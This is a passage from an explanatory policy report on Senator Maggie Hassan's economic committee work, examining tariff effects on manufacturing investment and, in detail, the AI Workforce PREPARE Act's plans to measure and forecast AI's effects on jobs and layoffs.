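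The August report focuses on investment. Building a factory takes years and is hard to undo, so a company that can't predict its costs has good reason to wait. To estimate the lost investment, the staff applied Bank of England research on how British companies behaved after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union to the Congressional Budget Office's January 2025 projections for business investment. They calculated that lasting uncertainty would reduce manufacturing investment by an average of 13 percent a year, or about $490 billion in total by 2029. Even if the uncertainty had ended at once, April's turmoil alone could have cost $42.2 billion.

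The $490 billion figure depends heavily on the comparison with Britain. The report's surveys are better evidence that manufacturers' outlook had changed. In December 2024, manufacturers expected to increase their capital spending by 5.2 percent in 2025, but by May they expected to cut it by 1.3 percent. In another survey, most named trade uncertainty as their top concern. Some manufacturers had also cited economic uncertainty as a reason for layoffs, and a nearly century-old Michigan clockmaker blamed tariffs when it announced it was closing.

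This evidence makes it likely that tariffs cost some factory jobs, but the staff did not estimate how many. They also noted that spending on factory construction had begun to fall in November 2024, before Trump took office, and attributed the decline partly to doubts about whether Biden-era subsidies would last.

Leaving AI out of this account was reasonable, because the White House chapter reports early signs of job losses in coding and customer service and doesn't suggest that AI was eliminating factory jobs in 2025. The omission matters more for the Minority's picture of investment. While manufacturers were cutting back, investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in the first half of 2025, up from 5.5 percent in 2024. According to the White House, that category makes up a quarter of all American investment. A worker deciding what to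 train for would need to know about both the factory slump the Democrats described and the computing boom the White House described.

### Scams and AI companies

Hassan's committee work on companies that use AI has mainly concerned fraud. In October 2026 she published the results of her investigation of Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. She criticized the company for neglecting Tinder's AI, including its outdated detection models, and found that views of scam profiles on Tinder had risen by more than 700 percent between May 2024 and December 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's press releases. Match Group introduced and expanded protections during the inquiry. In a separate report on international scam operations, the Minority recommended that Congress require a government-wide strategy and create a single place for victims to report scams, as Hassan's ReportScams.gov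 Act would do. This work may save people money, but it has little bearing on AI's effects on employment or wages.

### Living costs or a gap in the work?

The silence on AI and jobs appears to be a choice. Hassan had named lowering costs as her focus before taking the post, and in her letter she cites a poll in which 70 percent of Americans called the cost of living in their area not very affordable or not affordable at all. The cost of tariffs to households is also easier to measure. The staff could apply an estimate of the share consumers pay to the Treasury's monthly tariff revenue and arrive at about $1,745 per household over twelve months. No comparable method exists for AI's effect on a family's income. The Minority's ten most recent titles in the Joint Economic Committee's *Issue Briefs Archive* (2026), from September and October, follow the same priorities, covering fuel, drug prices,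 living costs and the conduct of the Trump administration.

The format of the response also partly explains why it doesn't reply to the AI chapter. The newest of its nine reprinted reports dates from February 2026, and the White House published the President's report in April. Only Hassan's letter and the short chapter introductions could have included a reply, so the lack of one is weak evidence that she was avoiding AI in particular.

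Even so, a focus on living costs doesn't fully explain the omission. Hassan's letter discussed lost factory jobs, so employment was within its scope, and what a family can afford depends on its pay as much as on prices. The committee had also received relevant testimony. Will Rinehart submitted *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization: How AI Is Reshaping the U.S. Economy* (2025) for its November 2025 hearing. The committee's Democrats had already produced a report on AI and workers in 2023, when less evidence was available.

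Hassan hasn't explained the omission in the response, but an emphasis on prices is the more likely reason. Even so, the Democrats should have used the committee's required reply to the President to address his report's most important claim about AI and workers. If demand for what workers produce doesn't grow as fast as the White House hopes, lower prices will do little to help the people who lose their jobs making those goods.

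## What has Hassan proposed for workers affected by AI?

Hassan's main proposal is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced in December 2025 with Hassan, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Jon Husted of Ohio. The bill is not a product of the Joint Economic Committee. It would require the federal government to measure and forecast AI's effects on jobs, and employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. It would not pay or retrain people who lose their jobs, but it would order a study of how a program to help them might work.

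### Hassan's reasons and the bill's progress

Senator Maggie Hassan said in her office's *Senator Hassan, Colleagues Introduce the Bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act* that workers must not be left behind as corporations adopt AI, and that the bill "helps ensure that increased automation does not result in fewer jobs." That overstates the bill's effect, because nothing in it stops an employer from replacing people with software. Banks talked about giving workers the skills to stay ahead of China.

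Hassan discussed the bill further on July 29, 2026, at a hearing on AI and the workforce held by a Senate labor subcommittee that Banks chairs. According to Rev's transcript, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*, she wanted AI's benefits to reach workers "and not just the wealthiest among us." She said the bill would help hold large corporations accountable by making them disclose publicly when they fired people in mass layoffs to replace them with AI. She had not spoken so directly about displacement at the Joint Economic Committee's hearings. She slightly overstated what the bill does, though. It adds a statement to a notice that employers already send to workers and officials, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the notice.

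The bill, S. 3339, went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on December 3, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, later became a cosponsor. In August 2026 the bill was still with the committee, according to Emma Ascott of the trade site Allwork.Space, and there is no sign that it has moved since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

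### How the bill would measure AI's effects

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* authorizes $53.5 million over five fiscal years, or less than $11 million a year. Several of its most important parts get no new money.

| Part of the bill | Who would do it | First deadline after passage | New money, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hub | Labor Department | 90 days | None |
| Temporary AI experts | Labor Department | None | $6 million |
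| Data on moves between jobs | Census Bureau | 18 months | None |
| Benchmarks for automation | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 270 days | $7 million |
| Voluntary company data | Bureau of Labor Statistics | None | $7 million |
| New survey questions | Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1 year | None |
| Statements in layoff notices | Employers | 1 year | None |
| Job forecasts | Labor Department | About 14 months | $18 million |
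| Forecasting contest | National Science Foundation | None | $6 million |
| Study of help for displaced workers | Labor Department | 2 years | $1 million |
| Consultation, data standards and help for states | Labor Department | 45 days | $8.5 million |

The hub would study how AI affects workers and plan for effects ranging from small to large. It could borrow staff from other agencies, states and private companies. The department could also hire up to 20 experts at a time, for two years each with a possible two-year extension, without going through the usual federal hiring process. Their basic pay couldn't exceed the top salary on the government's general pay scale. The department could add recruitment, relocation and retention incentives and performance awards, as long as the yearly total didn't exceed the Vice President's pay, which may still be too little to attract many people from AI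 companies.

The Census Bureau would publish figures on where workers in at least 15 occupations go after leaving their jobs. If AI reduced the number of customer service jobs, for example, the data could show whether the workers moved into sales, took lower-paid jobs or dropped out of the payroll records. If the bureau found the work impractical or too expensive, it could instead publish a report explaining the obstacles.

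The benchmarks would be repeatable tests of which tasks AI can automate or help people do. The government would offer prizes for designing them, and the bill names two problems that designers should avoid. An AI model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score. A test can also be so easy that every new model soon gets close to full marks, so it can no longer measure progress.

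Under the bill, AI developers and companies that use AI could volunteer anonymized data on how people use it at work. The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. The bill would also add AI questions to five existing federal surveys, including the Current Population Survey of households and the Census Bureau's main surveys of businesses. The questions would cover which tasks AI affects, how often people use it and whether it changes the skills a job requires.

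The forecasts get the most money, and their design is unusually careful. For each of at least 15 occupations, the department would normally publish a range for employment two, four and eight years ahead, running from the 20th to the 80th percentile of what it expects. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 60 percent of outcomes should fall inside the ranges. The department would later have to grade them with a "proper scoring rule," which rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe. The bill doesn't choose a rule, but a standard one for this kind of range is

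score = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the outcome misses it

where a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster expects employment in an occupation to change by between −10 and +2 percent, and another expects between −20 and 0 percent. If employment falls by 6 percent, the first scores 12 and the second 20, so the narrower forecast wins. If it falls by 14 percent, the first scores 12 + 5 × 4 = 32 and loses. Forecasters therefore can't do well by being vague or by pretending to be certain.

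### What a layoff notice would include

The layoff provision amends the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. That law requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*). A mass layoff generally means that 500 people lose their jobs, or 50 if they make up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce (Law and the Workplace, *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN*, 2026).

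Suppose an insurer with 240 employees at one site lays off 90 of them. That is 37.5 percent of the site's workforce, so the insurer has to give notice. Managers estimate that a language model now does the work of 60 of the 90, and that the other 30 lost their jobs because a large client left. Under the bill, the notice would have to state that:

- AI was a substantial factor in the layoff
- the insurer uses a language model to answer routine questions and draft claims letters
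- AI accounts for about 67 percent of the job losses (60 out of 90)
- the insurer had offered 20 of the workers a course in handling complex claims.

If the insurer had offered no training, it would only have to say so. If the site had employed 300 people, the same 90 layoffs would affect 30 percent of the workforce, and the insurer wouldn't have to send a notice.

The new statement applies to mass layoffs, which the WARN Act defines separately from plant closings. If the insurer replaced an entire call center with AI and closed it, the bill as written might not require the insurer to mention AI.

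### Do current statistics miss what AI does to work?

The bill assumes that they do, and the witnesses at the July hearing largely agreed. In her written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce*, the labor economist Liya Palagashvili (2026) explained that household surveys record a person's occupation but not how AI has changed its tasks. Business surveys record whether a company uses AI, but the government doesn't routinely connect the answers to hiring or pay. The reported share of businesses using AI also depends on how the question is worded. It rose from 10 to 17 percent when the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. Estimates of the share for 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent.

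Palagashvili still thought the evidence was good enough to reject the claim that AI was already causing broad job losses. She told the senators that about 95 percent of companies using AI reported no change in total employment. The figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of extra questions about AI in a Census Bureau survey. About 117,000 businesses, roughly 10 percent of those asked, answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Only 2 percent reported that AI had reduced employment, according to the paper's abstract.

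This is good evidence that few companies were cutting staff because of AI last winter, but it doesn't show how many jobs were lost. The survey counts companies, which vary widely in size. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that use AI, 980 have ten employees each and cut nobody, while the other 20 have 5,000 employees each and cut 5 percent of them. Only 2 percent of the companies have cut jobs, but 5,000 of their 109,800 workers, or 4.6 percent, have lost them. The survey could understate job losses in this way because large companies use AI more. Companies in the study were also more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it.

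A firm that replaces 30 clerks with 30 programmers can also report "no change," because its total headcount is the same. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it misses a freelance translator whose clients switch to AI. It also can't easily detect when one company's use of AI causes job losses at a competitor that doesn't use it.

Young workers may be the most important group that the 95 percent figure hides. Palagashvili cited two studies that found fewer 22-to-25-year-olds starting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, but no broad rise in unemployment. That suggests employers are hiring fewer beginners rather than laying people off. But AI may not be the main cause. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and young people in occupations with little exposure to AI have also struggled.

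Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found a similar pattern in national data. Since language models appeared, workers highly exposed to AI have had larger drops than other workers in job-finding and job-switching rates, and larger changes in the activities they do within a job.

Some of the missing workers may be working for themselves. Palagashvili found that between 2022–2023 and 2025, solo self-employment rose 20 percent in the ten occupations most exposed to AI and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Payroll data would record a consultant who leaves a firm to work alone as a lost job. She warned that her results don't show that AI caused the change.

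*Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026) describes how AI could stop workers from learning skills on the job, a loss that wouldn't show up in job counts. Heck leads research at Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that promotes hiring by skill instead of by degree. His team analyzed 130 million job changes and identified "gateway" jobs, which teach workers the skills they need for better-paid ones. For example, a customer service representative learns to calm angry callers and may use that skill to move into sales or human resources. If a chatbot takes the difficult calls, the representative may keep the job but stop learning, and not realize it until they apply for the next one. Heck presented this mainly as a risk and didn't measure how often it has happened.

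The case for better data is therefore strong, but the bill would leave out some of the most useful data. When Hassan asked Palagashvili which federal data gap was most urgent, she said the government should link companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare companies that use AI with those that don't, without relying on managers to say what caused a change. The bill would add the survey questions but wouldn't require that link. Palagashvili's colleague Revana Sharfuddin had recommended the same link to a House subcommittee in February 2026, along with a regular survey supplement on AI at work, permanent AI questions in business surveys, and coordinated reporting by the statistical agencies.

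### Would companies report accurately?

Employers may not know how many layoffs AI caused. The insurer was also losing a client, so its managers would have to guess how many of the 90 people would have kept their jobs without the software. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, questioned whether anyone can make such judgments reliably. Employers may also distort their answers, blaming the economy to avoid bad publicity or crediting AI to impress investors.

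The bill addresses this by having the Labor Department issue guidance and by accepting good-faith estimates. This makes the duty practical, but it also makes false answers hard to challenge. Since March 2025, New York has had a similar rule for employers with as few as 50 employees, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. When the state proposed the rule, Maurer (2025) warned in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* that identifying AI-related layoffs would be a challenge.

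Even honest layoff notices would miss most of AI's effect on jobs. They cover only a fraction of layoffs, as Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* pointed out, and a company that stops hiring graduates never has to file one. The most worrying evidence so far concerns hiring, so the notices, which Hassan emphasized in July, are probably not the most valuable part of the bill. The survey questions and the data on job moves should be more informative.

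Voluntary data may also be biased, because companies that use AI to help their staff may be happy to share their records, while those that use it to replace staff may withhold them. The bill directs the Labor Department to look for this bias and correct it, but that is hard without knowing much about the companies that don't take part. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed mandatory quarterly reports from federal agencies, public companies and some private ones, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. Their bill would reach more employers but still depend on companies to identify AI as the cause.

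### Would better data help displaced workers?

The proposal would not help workers directly, but supporters argue that it would improve the help other programs provide. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board in Indianapolis, told the July hearing that local boards are only as effective as the information they have. Jonathan Liebert of the Better Business Bureau of Southern Colorado, answering Hassan, said that knowing which jobs were disappearing would help schools decide what to teach. This is a fair argument, since training people for the wrong occupation wastes their time and public money, but the benefit depends on someone paying for the training.

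A Democratic bill introduced on the same day as Hassan's puts more of its money toward workers affected by AI than hers does. Mazie Hirono and her cosponsors proposed up to $90 million in grants in a single year for the workers most affected, and up to $160 million to train and recruit teachers, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*.

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the think tank Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. GovAI suggested strengthening unemployment insurance. Unlike a program limited to job losses caused by AI, unemployment insurance can pay people who lose their jobs without anyone having to prove that AI was responsible.

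### The Sanders report and the proposed commission

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the HELP Committee, working for Bernie Sanders, published a much more alarming estimate. They used ChatGPT to assess job descriptions and concluded that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, more than half the total, within ten years. That August, Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of the workforce, according to Nextgov, or roughly 10 to 12 million people.

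The main objection to the Sanders estimate is that it relies on ChatGPT's opinion of job descriptions rather than on measurement. ChatGPT could judge whether software might do a task, but the number of jobs lost also depends on what the software costs, whether customers accept it and how much demand grows. Palagashvili's testimony implies a similar criticism, because she treats a job as a set of tasks and argues that automating some of them needn't eliminate the job. The estimate is more useful as a warning about how much work AI might eventually be able to do than as a basis for planning budgets.

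The PREPARE Act would also let the government use language models to produce comparison forecasts of employment. The department would publish the methods and score the forecasts against actual employment, a safeguard that the Sanders report lacked.

S. 4046, the Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026, would set up a commission on AI's economic effects. A commission could consider taxes, benefits and training together, which Hassan's bill mostly doesn't attempt, but it would need good data. The two bills are compatible. Hassan did not mention S. 4046 or the Sanders report in her statement on the PREPARE Act or at the July hearing, and there is no other sign that she has endorsed either.

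### Retraining and income support

Hassan has backed more money for training. At the July hearing she promoted the Gateways to Careers Act, her bill with Todd Young, Susan Collins and Tim Kaine, which would fund local partnerships that train workers for particular careers. She asked Clark and Liebert how such programs could teach people the AI skills they need, and both supported the approach. Clark said employers had to help decide which skills to teach. The bill isn't limited to workers displaced by AI, which may be an advantage for the same reason as with unemployment insurance.

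Heck and Palagashvili also both suggested making the tax code as favorable to training as it is to machinery, but Hassan didn't take up that idea. Palagashvili testified that businesses can immediately deduct the full cost of equipment, while the comparable treatment for training is capped at $5,250 per employee and often excludes preparation for a new role. The Joint Economic Committee's Democrats had made a similar suggestion in a single sentence in 2023.

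On income support, Hassan has proposed only the $1 million study in the PREPARE Act. It would examine a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program," drawing on lessons from the federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Researchers would have to determine how to decide quickly who qualifies, what kinds of help work best and how much the program would cost. They would also consider pilot projects that assign help at random, so the government could compare similar workers who did and didn't receive it.

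Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, has proposed acting sooner. His September 2026 bill would set up a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities and require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in American workers, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). If Congress passed the PREPARE Act in December 2026, the act's study of adjustment assistance wouldn't be due until December 2028, and workers would receive no such assistance until Congress passed another law.
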